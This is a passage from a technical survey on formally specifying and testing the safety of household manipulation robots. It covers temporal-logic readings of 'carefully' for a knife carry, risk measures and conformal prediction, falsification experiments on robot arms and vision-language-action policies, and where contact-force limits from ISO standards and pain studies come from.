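Handover conflicts with the clearance limit. If the knife's handle is 0.12 m long, the hand taking it is at most 0.12 m from the blade, so every handover breaks a 0.30 m limit. The designer therefore needs an exception for handovers, with its own rules. For example, the handle must point towards the person, the knife must be still, and the robot must not let go until the person has a firm hold. The start of the exception is also hard to define. If it begins whenever a person reaches towards the robot, someone reaching past the robot for the salt will switch off the clearance rule.

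### Two readings of "carefully"

Even without handovers, two designers could reasonably disagree about what "carefully" requires. With v for the speed of the tip, and with invented limits, their formulas might be:

- Distance reading: G (d ≥ 0.30 m ∧ θ ≥ 60°)
- Slowness reading: G (d < 0.60 m → v ≤ 0.15 m/s)

The distance reading leaves a gap in case the person moves unexpectedly. The slowness reading lets people and robots work side by side and gives the person time to react. Suppose the robot carries the knife past the person like this:

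| Time (s) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance d (m) | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Blade angle θ | 85° | 78° | 72° | 75° | 88° |
| Tip speed v (m/s) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The robot is careful under the distance reading, with 0.04 m and 12° to spare, but careless under the slowness reading because it exceeds the speed limit at 2, 4 and 6 seconds.

The verdicts can also be reversed. Suppose the robot stops when the person leans across the worktop, and the person's arm comes within 0.22 m of the motionless knife. The robot then violates the distance reading by 0.08 m but satisfies the slowness reading. Joining the two formulas with "and" would detect both kinds of carelessness, but this second run would also count as a violation, even though stopping may have been the most careful thing the robot could do.

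### Four ways to treat a vague norm

The simplest approach is to choose one precise reading and publish it. Every tester then reaches the same verdict on the same trace, and anyone who thinks 0.30 m is too short can dispute that number. Cui and colleagues automate the choice. A language model describes a risk in several ways and translates each description into several formulas, and a two-stage vote selects one formula as a hard constraint. *STeP* (2026) offers some evidence that explicit rules help. It gives a robot's planner STL constraints for four categories of tasks, and the share of runs that both succeeded and satisfied the constraints rose most in tasks with fragile objects.

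However, a vote may choose the wrong reading, because the formula a language model produces most often may not be the one that people would accept. Kim and colleagues therefore include omitted constraints among the failures that can make a plausible-looking run unsafe. Precise rules also have arbitrary cutoffs. In SafeManip, a robot may put down a fragile object if at most two other objects are within 1 cm of it at the same height, but a third makes the placement a violation.

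A tester can instead keep several readings and report where they disagree. A run is careful if it satisfies all of them, careless if it violates all of them, and disputed otherwise. Philosophers of language call a closely related theory of vagueness supervaluationism. This approach shows real disagreements that a single number would hide, and the added monitors need little extra computation. A search can look for disputed runs by maximising the smaller of two scores: the robustness of the distance reading and the negated robustness of the slowness reading. The weakness is that someone still has to choose the readings. Three readings for each of the five parts of careful handling would give 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and with so many, almost every run might be disputed.

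Degrees of carefulness avoid a sudden change at 0.30 m. For example, the degree could rise evenly from 0 at a clearance of 0.15 m to 1 at 0.45 m. A pass at 0.31 m would then score 0.53 and one at 0.29 m would score 0.47, which fits the intuition that 2 cm hardly matters. But the designer has to justify two constants, and setting a pass mark reintroduces a sudden change. Degrees can also give odd results in formulas. If "not" subtracts the degree from 1 and "or" takes the maximum, a run with a degree of 0.5 is "careful or not careful" only to degree 0.5, whereas that statement is true on every precise reading of "careful".

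The remaining approach is to have a trained model judge each case. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) tests this approach with its ASIMOV benchmark. The benchmark gives a vision-language model a description of a situation, sometimes with an image, and measures how well the model's judgments of whether an instruction is desirable there match people's. In some tests the model also receives a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language. Such a model could account for a child at the table or a blunt butter knife even if no rule mentioned either.

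The model's answer, however, comes without a margin and may change when someone rewords the question or updates the model. ASIMOV's questions are also about instructions, whereas carelessness with a knife usually lies in the motion. "Put the knife in the drawer" is an acceptable instruction in both of the runs above. Agreement with people on these questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell whether a blade passed 0.31 m or 0.27 m from someone's arm.

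For testing, it makes sense to let monitors settle the runs that get the same verdict under every reading of the norm. A person, or a model whose verdicts people have checked on recorded motions, can then review the rest, using the formulas' measurements of clearance, angle and speed at every step.

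## Specifying probability and risk in unpredictable homes

While a robot carries a knife, a cat may jump onto the worktop, a wet handle may turn in the gripper, or a person may step back without looking. These events and the policy's own choices vary between runs of the same task, so the robustness score is a random quantity. No designer can guarantee that the score never falls below zero in a kitchen where someone can walk into the blade. The formula can still use "always" for a single run, but the requirement on the robot has to limit how often runs violate the formula, or how badly.

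### Where the probability goes

The most direct requirement limits the probability that a run violates the whole formula φ:

P(the run satisfies φ) ≥ 1 − δ

If φ is the clearance clause and δ is 0.01, at most one carry in a hundred may bring the knife within 0.30 m of the person at any point. *Shrinking Horizon Model Predictive Control with Signal Temporal Logic Constraints* (2017) uses this form for planning and reduces it to limits on individual predicates, which are easier to handle. The reduction is conservative, so it can rule out plans that meet the original limit.

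A designer can also put the probability inside the predicates. Sadigh and Kapoor (2015), in *Safe Control under Uncertainty*, introduced a probabilistic STL in which a predicate counts as true at a given moment if its probability exceeds 1 − ε. With ε = 0.01, the clearance clause becomes:

G[0 s, 8 s] (P(d ≥ 0.30 m) > 0.99)

This version is much more permissive, because it limits the risk at each moment but not over the whole carry. If each of the 161 steps in a recording with 20 steps per second had an independent 1% chance of a violation, 80% of carries would contain at least one, compared with 1% if all the steps of a carry failed together or not at all. A designer who doesn't know how the steps are related can guarantee an overall risk of at most 1% by allowing only 0.01/161, or about 0.006%, at each step.

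Probabilistic predicates suit a robot that plans with uncertain estimates. In one of Sadigh and Kapoor's simulations, a quadrotor learns the position of a ceiling from its sensors during the flight. At every step it has to be in free space with a probability above 95%, according to its latest estimate. If the estimate follows a normal distribution, such a predicate turns into an ordinary limit with a safety margin. For a clearance with mean m and standard deviation s, the 99% version is:

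m − 2.33 s > 0.30 m

With s = 3 cm, the mean clearance has to be about 0.37 m. But clearance from people doesn't always follow a normal distribution. Suppose a toddler has a 97% chance of staying 1 m away and a 3% chance of running to within 0.2 m. The mean is then 0.976 m and the standard deviation 0.136 m, so m − 2.33 s is 0.66 m. The test passes, although the true probability of adequate clearance is only 97%.

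"Not" also has a different meaning in this logic. At the 95% level, "not close" holds only when the robot is 95% sure that the person isn't close. If it is 60% sure that the person is close, neither "close" nor "not close" holds. The rule "not close, or slow" therefore makes the robot slow down whenever it is unsure. With the ordinary "not", the robot could move fast until it was 95% sure that the person was close.

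Neither form distinguishes a violation of 1 cm from one of 25 cm. A risk measure does, by condensing the whole distribution of scores into one number that emphasises the bad runs. Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications*, apply such measures to the cost Z = −ρ, where ρ is the robustness of the complete formula. Two of them are:

- Value-at-risk, VaR_β(Z), is the smallest value that Z stays at or below with a probability of at least β.
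- Conditional value-at-risk, CVaR_β(Z), is the minimum over α of α + E[max(Z − α, 0)] / (1 − β), where E is the expected value. For a continuous distribution, this is the average cost in the worst 1 − β share of runs.

The requirement CVaR_0.95(−ρ) ≤ −0.02 m means that the worst 5% of carries must have an average margin of at least 2 cm. Value-at-risk adds less to a specification because, as *Control Design for Risk-Based Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) notes, it is closely related to a limit on probability. For example, VaR_0.95(−ρ) ≤ 0 requires only that ρ is at least zero in 95% of runs. Designers can also use risk measures inside predicates, as *Control Barrier Functions for Nonholonomic Systems under Risk Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) does.

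### Two policies with the same failure rate

Suppose a tester runs two policies 100 times each and scores the clearance clause. Both policies break it twice, and in both cases the next three worst runs have a margin of 5 cm:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Two worst runs | −0.01 m each | −0.25 m each |
| Next three runs | +0.05 m each | +0.05 m each |
| Failure rate | 2% | 2% |
| Mean of the worst five runs | +0.026 m | −0.07 m |
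| Mean of all runs, if the other 95 average 0.20 m | 0.191 m | 0.187 m |

The mean of the worst five is (−0.02 + 0.15)/5 = +0.026 m for policy A and (−0.50 + 0.15)/5 = −0.07 m for policy B. Policy B twice brought the blade within 5 cm of the person, which the failure rate doesn't show and the overall mean hardly shows.

The tail average can also hide violations. Policy A's is positive even though the robot broke the rule twice, because three near misses outweigh two small violations. A tester therefore needs to report the failure rate as well.

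Only five runs determine each tail average, so it is also very uncertain. Lindemann and colleagues give an upper bound for the true CVaR, which adds this amount to the estimate from N runs:

√(5 ln(3/η) / (N(1 − β))) × (b − a)

Here η is the accepted chance of error, and a and b are the lowest and highest possible scores. If the tester cuts off the clearance margin at −0.30 m and +0.30 m and accepts a 5% chance of error, 100 runs give an allowance of 1.21 m, twice the range. Reducing the allowance to 5 cm would take about 59,000 runs. The bound is loose because it holds for any distribution of scores within the range, but two violations per policy are weak evidence about the tails in any case.

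The same study compared four neural networks that keep a simulated car in its lane, with 1,000 runs each. One rule limited the distance from the planned path to 2.25 m. The controller with the best mean score broke this rule in 13.7% of runs, while the runner-up broke it in 2.5% and had a lower value-at-risk. On a rule about correcting the car's direction, both controllers succeeded in every run, but which one had the lower value-at-risk changed between the 90% and 95% levels. The researchers dropped CVaR after the first rule because even 1,000 runs gave very wide bounds on it.

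A risk measure has the same units as the robustness it is computed from. The choice of scale never changes a failure rate, but it can change which violations dominate a tail average. Lindemann and colleagues let a designer convert robustness into a monetary cost, but only after the minimum has mixed the units of different clauses. It is safer to calculate a tail average for each clause in its own unit. That unit can also be time, as in *Temporal Robustness of Stochastic Signals* (2022), which applies risk measures to how far events can shift in time before the verdict changes.

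### What a series of clean runs can support

If a robot breaks a rule in a share p of its runs, the chance of n clean independent runs is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that still gives this result a 5% chance satisfies:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. With 95% confidence, the failure rate is at most 3% after 100 runs without a violation, and at most 1% after 300. A robot that puts a knife away twice a day does so 730 times a year, so a rate of 1% could still mean about seven violations a year. Lowering the limit to one violation a year would take about 2,200 runs without a violation. For the two policies above, with two violations in 100 runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is 6.2%.

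The lowest violation rate among successful ManiGuard rollouts is 6%. At that rate, 50 runs have a 95% chance of including at least one violation, so the 3/n bound matters mainly for much safer robots.

The bound applies only to runs in which the robot could have broken the rule. If the robot didn't lift the knife in 120 of 300 runs, only 180 runs count and the bound is 1.7%. The bound also doesn't apply to a falsification search, which chooses its conditions instead of drawing them at random. A clean record is weaker evidence when the policy was selected as the best of several. A policy with a true failure rate of 1% has a 4.9% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure, so among 20 such policies, there is a 63% chance that at least one does.

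Independence is the hardest condition to meet. If a tester performs ten carries in each of 30 homes, and the layout of the home determines whether the robot fails, the 300 runs contain only 30 independent results. The upper limit on failure is then 10% of homes rather than 1% of carries. To avoid this problem, the tester can pick homes at random and count one run from each. In a simulator, the tester can make the runs independent by drawing new conditions for each one, but the limit then applies only to simulated homes.

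### When a person may intervene

Probabilities can also come from a model instead of test runs. In the planning method of Muvvala and colleagues, which looks for the strategy most likely to satisfy an LTLf formula, that model is a stochastic game. The robot and the person take turns, and their actions can have random outcomes. A program repeatedly updates p(s), the probability of satisfying the formula from state s, where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′:

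- On the robot's turn, p(s) = the maximum over actions a of Σ T(s, a, s′) p(s′).
- On the person's turn, p(s) = the minimum over actions a of the same sum.

The minimum means that the person makes the worst possible choice for the robot, so the designer doesn't have to know what the person wants. Suppose the robot may put the knife in a near or a far drawer, and the person may place a tray in the way. With invented numbers, the chance of keeping hold of the knife is 0.98 on the short route and 0.95 on the long one. If the robot keeps hold of it, the chances of satisfying the formula are:

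| | Tray in the way | No tray |
|---|---|---|
| Near drawer | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Far drawer | 0.97 | 0.99 |

If the person makes the worst choice for the robot, the near drawer's value is 0.98 × 0.60 = 0.59 and the far drawer's is 0.95 × 0.97 = 0.92, so the robot goes to the far one. If we instead model the person as placing the tray at random in 2% of cases, the values become 0.96 and 0.94, and the robot goes to the near one.

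The result therefore depends on the model of the person, which is a serious objection to relying on any single probability from such a game. Muvvala and colleagues reply that designers can use past data to estimate how likely people are to move particular objects, and that the game assumes less than a model in which people act purely at random. A designer can also solve the game under several models of the person. In this example, choosing the far drawer lowers the probability by 2 percentage points if the person is harmless and raises it by 33 if the person obstructs the robot.

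Another assumption is how often the person may act. Earlier work capped the total number of interventions, so the robot would plan for no more once the cap was reached, even though a person who has intervened 30 times is likely to do so again. Muvvala and colleagues replace this cap with a ratio of human to robot actions, or with a fixed chance that the person stops for good. If the ratio is one to one, the person can undo everything the robot does, so the robot can't guarantee that it will finish. If the person has a 5% chance of stopping at every state, the robot can still win.

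The computing time and memory the method needs grow quickly. With five objects and nine locations, the one-action-each game had 2.3 million states and took 11 minutes to solve, and with ten locations the program ran out of memory. The person in these games can only move objects between listed locations, so a designer would have to add states to represent someone leaning towards the blade. A list of locations also cannot directly represent a clearance of 0.30 m.

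### Conformal prediction during a run

A failure rate describes the robot before a run begins. Halfway through a knife carry, the trace so far gives more specific information. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, use it to calculate a lower limit for the final robustness:

1. A neural network, trained on earlier runs, predicts the rest of the trace, and a program computes the robustness of the completed trace.
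2. On K separate calibration runs, the program records by how much the predicted robustness exceeded the true one.
3. It sorts these errors from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, as the allowance C.
4. In a new run, it subtracts C from the predicted robustness. The true robustness is at least as high as the result with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

This works even if the predictions are poor, although C will then be large. If all runs are independent and come from the same distribution, the new error is equally likely to take any rank among the K + 1 errors. With 99 calibration runs and δ = 0.05, C is the 95th smallest error. If C is 0.06 m, a predicted margin of 0.09 m gives a lower limit of 0.03 m, and the robot can continue. A predicted margin of 0.04 m gives a lower limit of −0.02 m, which is a reason to slow down or stop.

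The researchers tested the method on a simulated F-16 that had to stay above 750 m for the next 200 time steps. They used 5,680 calibration runs and δ = 0.05, and the lower limit was correct in 96 of 100 test runs. A second version limits the error at every future step, so it can show which predicate is at risk of being violated. But it divides δ among the 200 steps, so it needs at least 3,999 calibration runs, compared with 19 for the version above.

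The guarantee is an average over all runs, including those in which the lower limit is negative. If the monitor gives a positive limit in only 10% of carries and δ = 0.05, up to half of those carries could still end in a violation. A tester should therefore also measure the violation rate among runs with a positive limit.

### When the homes change

Both conformal prediction and the 3/n bound assume that future runs come from the same distribution as the test runs. But homes change, and people may step closer to a robot once they trust it. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) allows for a limited change in the distribution. One of its measures of that change is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the total variation is at most ε,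 the failure rate can rise by at most ε. For example, 300 runs without a failure give an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, which becomes 6% if ε is 0.05.

For conformal prediction, the correction is to set C at a higher percentile of the calibration errors, roughly 1 − δ + ε. With δ = 5% and ε = 3%, C is approximately the 98th percentile instead of the 95th. If ε is as large as δ, no finite allowance is enough, however many calibration runs there are.

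Small physical changes can exceed this limit. In the main test, a simulated Franka arm moved a box and had to keep its speed down near a human inspector. The researchers drew the box's starting position from a square with 20 cm sides, then shifted the square 1 cm along both axes. The two squares overlap by 90%, so the total variation distance between the starting-position distributions is already about 10%, which would void a guarantee at δ = 5%. The researchers instead estimated the change in the prediction errors, which can't be larger than the change in the full traces and may be much smaller. However, their estimate used 800 runs from the new setting, and a tester with that many runs could calibrate on them directly. The inspector stood at a fixed point, and the study excluded runs in which the robot failed to place the box, so it provides little evidence about moving people or slippery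 objects.

In *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, a later version for groups of drones, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that ε is often unknown in advance and then serves as a setting for extra caution. The guarantee therefore depends on a value the tester has to assume, but it can still show how much change is possible before a conclusion no longer holds.

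Separate tests are more informative for changes that a tester can name. Suppose toddlers are present during 5% of carries, but all 300 clean runs took place without one. Those runs bound the failure rate at 1% when no toddler is present but set no bound when one is, so the overall rate could be as high as 0.95 × 1% + 5% = 5.95%. Another 300 clean runs with a simulated toddler or a moving dummy would bound the rate with a toddler present at 1% too, provided that the stand-in moves like a real child.

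## Experiments that search for specification violations in manipulation

Most falsification research has used cars, aircraft and industrial plants, and only a few experiments have tested robot arms. In *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*, Song, Lyu and colleagues (2022) trained neural-network controllers for systems such as a cruise control, a wind turbine and a rocket lander, none of which involves manipulation. They found that existing falsification methods were not effective enough on these controllers. The main experiment on manipulation is *Towards Building AI-CPS with NVIDIA Isaac Sim* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2023), which presents a benchmark and a falsification tool for a simulated arm. A software engineering conference published the work in 2024.

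### The Isaac Sim benchmark

Isaac Sim is a physics simulator from Nvidia. The benchmark has eight tasks for a seven-joint Franka Panda arm: reaching a point, stacking a cube, inserting a peg into a hole, balancing a ball on a tray, catching a thrown ball, pushing a ball into a hole, opening a door and laying a cloth on a table. The controllers are neural networks trained with reinforcement-learning methods such as TRPO and PPO. They read the positions of the arm and the object directly from the simulator, so they are much simpler than VLAs, which work from camera images and instructions.

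The search changes only the starting position of the object or its target. The RTAMT library computes the STL robustness of each trace. The researchers compared random search with two optimisers. Nelder-Mead moves a small group of points towards lower robustness, while dual annealing sometimes accepts higher robustness to explore elsewhere. They tested each controller in 30 trials of at most 300 simulations each.

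Dual annealing did best overall. For the TRPO controllers on ball pushing and peg insertion, it succeeded in one trial fewer than random search, a difference well within chance for 30 trials. It had a clear advantage on the other tasks. Nelder-Mead did poorly throughout. The controllers had performed satisfactorily in ordinary evaluation on most tasks and had coped well with noise added to their actions, but the searches found starting positions from which they failed.

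Random search competes well with score-guided search when failures are common. If 1% of starting positions lead to a violation, 300 random simulations have a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 0.1% do, the chance falls to 26%, and using the score to guide the search can help more.

### Why a search can get stuck

Zhou and colleagues suggest that Nelder-Mead failed because STL robustness is a highly nonlinear function with many local optima. A local optimum here is a starting position that scores lower than its neighbours but isn't the lowest overall.

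A formula for completing a task can easily produce such dips. Suppose, with an invented tolerance, that the peg must at some point come within 5 mm of its final place in the hole:

F[0 s, 10 s] (e ≤ 5 mm)

Here e is the peg's distance from that place. "Eventually" keeps the best moment, so the robustness is 5 mm minus the smallest distance. If the tester moves the hole in steps of 1 cm, the results might be:

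| Position of the hole (cm) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest distance e (mm) | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 140 |
| Robustness (mm) | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4.1 | −135 |

At 4 cm the peg jams on the rim and never goes in. A search that only follows falling scores will settle at 1 cm, because the score rises on both sides of it. The highest score is right next to the violation. Since a distance can't be negative, every successful run scores between 0 and 5 mm, and differences within that range reflect how precisely the peg came to rest, not how close it was to jamming.

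A clearance margin usually guides a search better than a force margin, because it shrinks gradually as the person stands closer, while a force margin stays constant until contact.

### Completion is not safety

In the Isaac Sim experiments, the monitor checks whether the robot completed its task. A violation therefore means that the peg stayed outside the hole or the door stayed shut, which may be harmless. The knife carry shows how differently a search behaves with a formula about harm. Compare a robot that never picks up the knife with one that puts it away but swings it past the person:

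| | Knife stays on the worktop | Knife swings past the person into the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Final depth in the drawer | −0.40 m | 0.01 m |
| Robustness of F (depth ≥ 0.005 m) | −0.405 m | +0.005 m |
| Smallest clearance d | 0.62 m | 0.12 m |
| Robustness of G (d ≥ 0.30 m) | +0.32 m | −0.18 m |

A search that minimises the completion score will report the idle robot and count the dangerous run as a success, while one that minimises the clearance score will report the dangerous run and pass the idle robot. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that falsification can find weaknesses in trained manipulation controllers, but it doesn't show how often those controllers behave dangerously or how easily a search would find that behaviour.

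Task failures and safety violations overlap. A robot that lets a ball roll off a tray has failed at its task and might also have broken something. A tester can rescore the saved traces with safety formulas without running new simulations, but a search for task failures will have collected few runs in which the robot completed the task unsafely.

The replication package includes the tasks and the falsification tool, so other researchers could replace the formulas, but they would also have to change the scenes. The optimiser can only find harms that are possible in the simulated scene, and none of the eight tasks involves a person, so it could not test a rule about clearance from people.

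### Mapping the score instead of minimising it

Innes and Ramamoorthy (2021), in *Automated Testing with Temporal Logic Specifications for Robotic Controllers*, used STL scores for a different purpose: to learn how the score varies over the whole range of conditions, including where the robot nearly fails. Their program fits a statistical model that predicts the score at untested conditions. It then runs the next simulation where the prediction is likely to be most wrong or most uncertain, and updates the model. The score uses the arithmetic-geometric mean instead of the minimum.

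They tested three simulated tasks, with r for the position of the gripper, c for the cube, p for a puck and g for the goal:

- **Reach:** F[0 s, 1 s] (‖r − c‖ ≤ 0.05 m). The gripper must come within 5 cm of a cube in one second. The tests varied the cube's position on the table.
- **Pick and place:** (grasp → ‖r − c‖ ≤ 0.1 m) U[0 s, 30 s] (‖c − g‖ ≤ 0.05 m). If the robot grasps the cube, it must not drop it before reaching the goal. The tests varied the cube's mass from 20 to 70 g.
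- **Slide:** F[0 s, 2 s] G[0 s, 2 s] (‖p − g‖ ≤ 0.1 m). The robot must knock a puck to a target, where it has to stay. The tests varied the target's position.

In the pick-and-place results, the score is flat for cubes from 20 to about 35 g because the robot easily completes the task. Between about 35 and 60 g, it jumps up and down because the cube slips out of the gripper at different stages of the movement. From 60 g, it is flat again because the robot can't lift the cube. A falsifier that starts at 25 g gets almost the same score at 22 and 30 g, so the scores don't guide it toward heavier cubes. The jumps in the score support Zhou and colleagues' explanation, although they come from a different task and a different definition of robustness.

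This formula is the closest of the three to a safety rule, since it forbids dropping the cube. But it uses strong until, so the robot also has to reach the goal within 30 seconds. Runs where the cube is too heavy to lift therefore violate the formula even though the cube never falls. With weak until, those runs would count as failed tasks rather than drops, provided a failed attempt to lift the cube doesn't register as a grasp. A search for dropped objects would then have to find the masses at which the robot can lift the cube but the cube slips partway.

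For the sliding task, the researchers took a controller that others had trained and lowered the table's friction from 0.1 to 0.06. The model predicted failures for targets far from the robot, where the puck slid off the table. It also revealed an unexpected group of failures in one corner, where the robot hit the puck too hard and couldn't get behind it in time to correct the shot. A falsifier that stops at its first violation might have reported only a puck sliding off the table and missed the failures in this corner. The formula doesn't distinguish a puck that falls off the table from one that stops 15 cm short of the target. Distinguishing them would require a rule such as G on(puck, table).

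Choosing tests adaptively helped most when the score varied smoothly. Starting from 50 evenly spread simulations and adding up to 200 more, the method predicted the reaching score better than random or evenly spread tests at most budgets. For pick and place, it did only about as well as even spacing, because the statistical model assumes the score varies to a similar degree everywhere. On the sliding task, it needed 50 to 60 additional simulations to catch up with even spacing, then overtook it.

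### Vision-language-action policies

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to search for conditions under which a VLA violates a temporal-logic formula. Researchers have done the searching and the temporal-logic checking separately.

Several groups score VLAs with formulas but don't search for violations. Mensah and Kress-Gazit compute STL robustness for policies that start from a fixed set of initial conditions. Peng and colleagues check LTLf rules, whose true-or-false verdicts would give an optimiser little information to guide a search. Others use formulas to improve the robot's behaviour. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) describes a program that adjusts a robot's actions while it moves so that they satisfy an STL formula about regions to visit and avoid. With the program, all 200 runs in each setting satisfied the formula, whereas the unmodified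 policies violated it every time.

Other groups search for failures without using temporal logic. *FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) looks for scenes in which four VLAs fail to pick up an object. Each run yields only a pass or a fail, so the program trains a classifier on earlier scenes and uses the predicted probability of failure to choose new ones, much as falsification uses robustness. Nvidia's GR00T-N1.6 succeeded in 64.4% of runs when a baseline method chose the scenes and 34.7% when FATE-VLA did. *VLAMotor* (2026) also counts failed tasks, and the three VLAs it tested failed in more than 88% of cases on every task. Because these methods seek out hard scenes, the rates measure how well the search works and don't estimate how often a robot would fail in a typical kitchen.

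Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, vary 25 features of a scene, including object positions, lighting and camera angle. They run the policy four times in each scene and score it by the share of runs that fail. This score has so few possible values that many scenes tie, which gives the optimiser little guidance. They therefore compare each scene's score with a threshold that rises gradually as the search finds more failures among similar scenes. They also set the score to zero if all four runs fail, because they want some successful runs to train the policy on. This score would be unsuitable for finding the worst hazards, because a safety tester would want to keep the scenes where every run fails.

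*RedVLA* (2026) is the closest to a search for harm. It adds a hazardous object to an ordinary scene and uses the robot's trajectory to adjust the scene, making a chosen safety violation more likely while keeping the task feasible. A predicate detects the violation, and requiring that it never becomes true is equivalent to the formula G ¬violation. However, the search doesn't minimise a robustness score. Rules with an order or a deadline, such as closing a jar before lifting it, would need more than one such predicate.

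Computing time alone doesn't explain why nobody has combined the two halves. On a desktop computer with one graphics card, Mensah and Kress-Gazit measured 15.7 milliseconds per step for the policy, 7.2 for the simulator and about 4 for monitoring. A 520-step rollout, as in their drawer example, therefore takes about 14 seconds. A search with 300 rollouts would take about 70 minutes, not counting scene resets.

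Randomness is a more serious difficulty. If a VLA can move differently each time, the same kitchen might score +0.04 m in one rollout and −0.02 m in the next. The optimiser then can't separate the effect of new conditions from chance. Averaging four rollouts per scene would reduce this problem, but the search would take more than four hours. The average could also hide a rare violation, so the program should still save every rollout with a negative score.

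### What a violation proves

A negative score proves that the simulated robot can violate the formula from at least one permitted starting condition. As Manganaris and colleagues explain, this doesn't require an exhaustive search, since one failing run disproves that the robot always satisfies the formula. That run doesn't show how often the robot violates the formula, because the optimiser deliberately searched for conditions that cause violations.

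The violation also has to occur under conditions the robot could meet outside the simulator, which is why *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) allows only "admissible" inputs in its definition of falsification. A violation that requires a mug to start halfway inside a wall doesn't reveal a flaw in the policy. If the policy behaves randomly, the tester needs to save the random seed or the actions to reproduce the run, and then repeat the same conditions with new seeds to estimate how often they lead to the violation.

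The formula can also be wrong. In one LIBERO task that Mensah and Kress-Gazit examined, a robot had to put two mugs on two plates. The policy π0.5 failed in five of 50 rollouts, each time by less than 4 mm, although both mugs were resting on their plates. A falsifier that stops at the first negative score could easily return a run like these, so someone has to watch the failing run before attributing the failure to the robot.

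A search that finds no violation proves much less than one that finds a violation. In the Isaac Sim experiments, dual annealing falsified controllers on which Nelder-Mead did poorly, with the same formulas and the same limit on simulations. A tester who had used only Nelder-Mead could have wrongly concluded that those controllers were reliable.

If random search finds no violations, that result limits the likely failure rate, whereas the same result from dual annealing does not. By the 3/n bound, 9,000 random simulations without a violation would mean that at most about 0.03% of starting positions lead to one. This limit applies only to the simulated range of positions and the formula that the monitor checked. If the formula required only that the knife end up in the drawer, 9,000 runs without a violation wouldn't show how close the blade came to anyone on the way.

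## Where threshold constants come from

The knife rule's limits of 0.30 m, 60° and 40 N are invented. Limits for testing a real robot need a justification, which can come from measurements of people, a designer's judgment, or recordings of how people and robots behave.

### Measuring when contact hurts

Contact-force thresholds are based on more human data than any others. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for industrial robots that work beside people, sets limits for 29 places on the body. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* explains that, under this specification, unintended contact must not stress the body beyond the onset of pain or cause even a slight injury.

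Some of these limits come from an experiment at the University of Mainz, which DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* summarises. (DGUV is the German Social Accident Insurance, which paid for the study.) The researchers tested 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66. As DGUV describes the set-up, they held each body part in position while a machine pressed a small square plunger with rounded edges against it. The force rose steadily, and the pain threshold was the lowest force that the person found painful. Thresholds varied widely between people and between places on the body:

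| Place | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chewing muscle | 9 N | 15 N | 26 N |
| Index fingertip, non-dominant hand | 35 N | 58 N | 102 N |

At the knife rule's limit of 40 N, more than 90% of these people would feel pain in the chewing muscle, and between 10% and 50% would feel it in the fingertip. A designer who wants to use such data therefore needs a separate limit for each body part, for example:

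G ((touch(jaw) → f ≤ 9 N) ∧ (touch(finger) → f ≤ 35 N))

The monitor then has to know which part of the body the robot is touching. These two limits are the 10th percentiles, so one person in ten would still feel pain below them, compared with half if the limits were the medians. The experiment supplies only the distribution, so someone still has to decide what share of people the robot may hurt.

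Pain thresholds are a conservative substitute for injury thresholds. The 12,047 measurements caused only 16 bruises, and DGUV concludes that the pain thresholds are safe limits for clamping and squeezing at the tested points on the body in healthy people. But 40 of the 100 subjects were metal workers, who had higher thresholds than the others, so the figures may be too high for an ordinary household.

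Slow pressing also differs from a blow. According to *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, the limits for impacts in ISO/TS 15066 come from literature surveys. Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, says that no one has ever verified the existing limits in experiments on people. That claim is too broad for the limits based on the Mainz study, but the lack of verification is a serious weakness in the others. The institute has since tested over 100 people with a pendulum and a pressing device, and calculated new limits for impacts and clamping.

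### Which robots the standards cover

The second edition of ISO 10218-2, ISO's standard for industrial robot applications, incorporates most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066 (ISO, 2025). The contact limits are in an informative annex, which offers guidance. The annex on the separation distance between people and moving robots is normative, so it is part of the requirements.

A separation distance depends on speeds and reaction times. If a hand approaches at 1.5 m/s, it covers 0.30 m in 0.2 seconds. A blunt robot arm could prevent a collision injury by stopping within that time. But a stationary knife can still cut a hand that moves into it, so the robot in the knife example would have to detect the hand and pull the blade away.

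ISO 10218-2 assumes that everyone near the robot is a working adult. ISO (2025) excludes household consumer products, service robots that the public can approach, and inherently dangerous loads, such as acids or molten metal.

Household robots fall under a different standard, ISO 13482. Its first edition covers personal care robots, and in it ISO (2014) notes that no exhaustive and internationally recognised pain or injury limits for impacts existed at the time. According to ISO, a second edition covering service robots more broadly had reached the approval stage as a final draft by mid-2026. The earlier draft that ISO (2024) circulated for comment has clauses on collisions, physical contact and extreme temperatures, but no annex of contact limits like the one in ISO 10218-2.

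Designers of household tests may therefore have to borrow limits from industry. Mensah and Kress-Gazit borrowed the 140 N limit in their stove test, where it also applied to presses on the stove button. Data on human pain don't justify that limit for contact with a button. A limit to protect the stove would have to be based on the force that breaks it.

### Bodies and contacts without data

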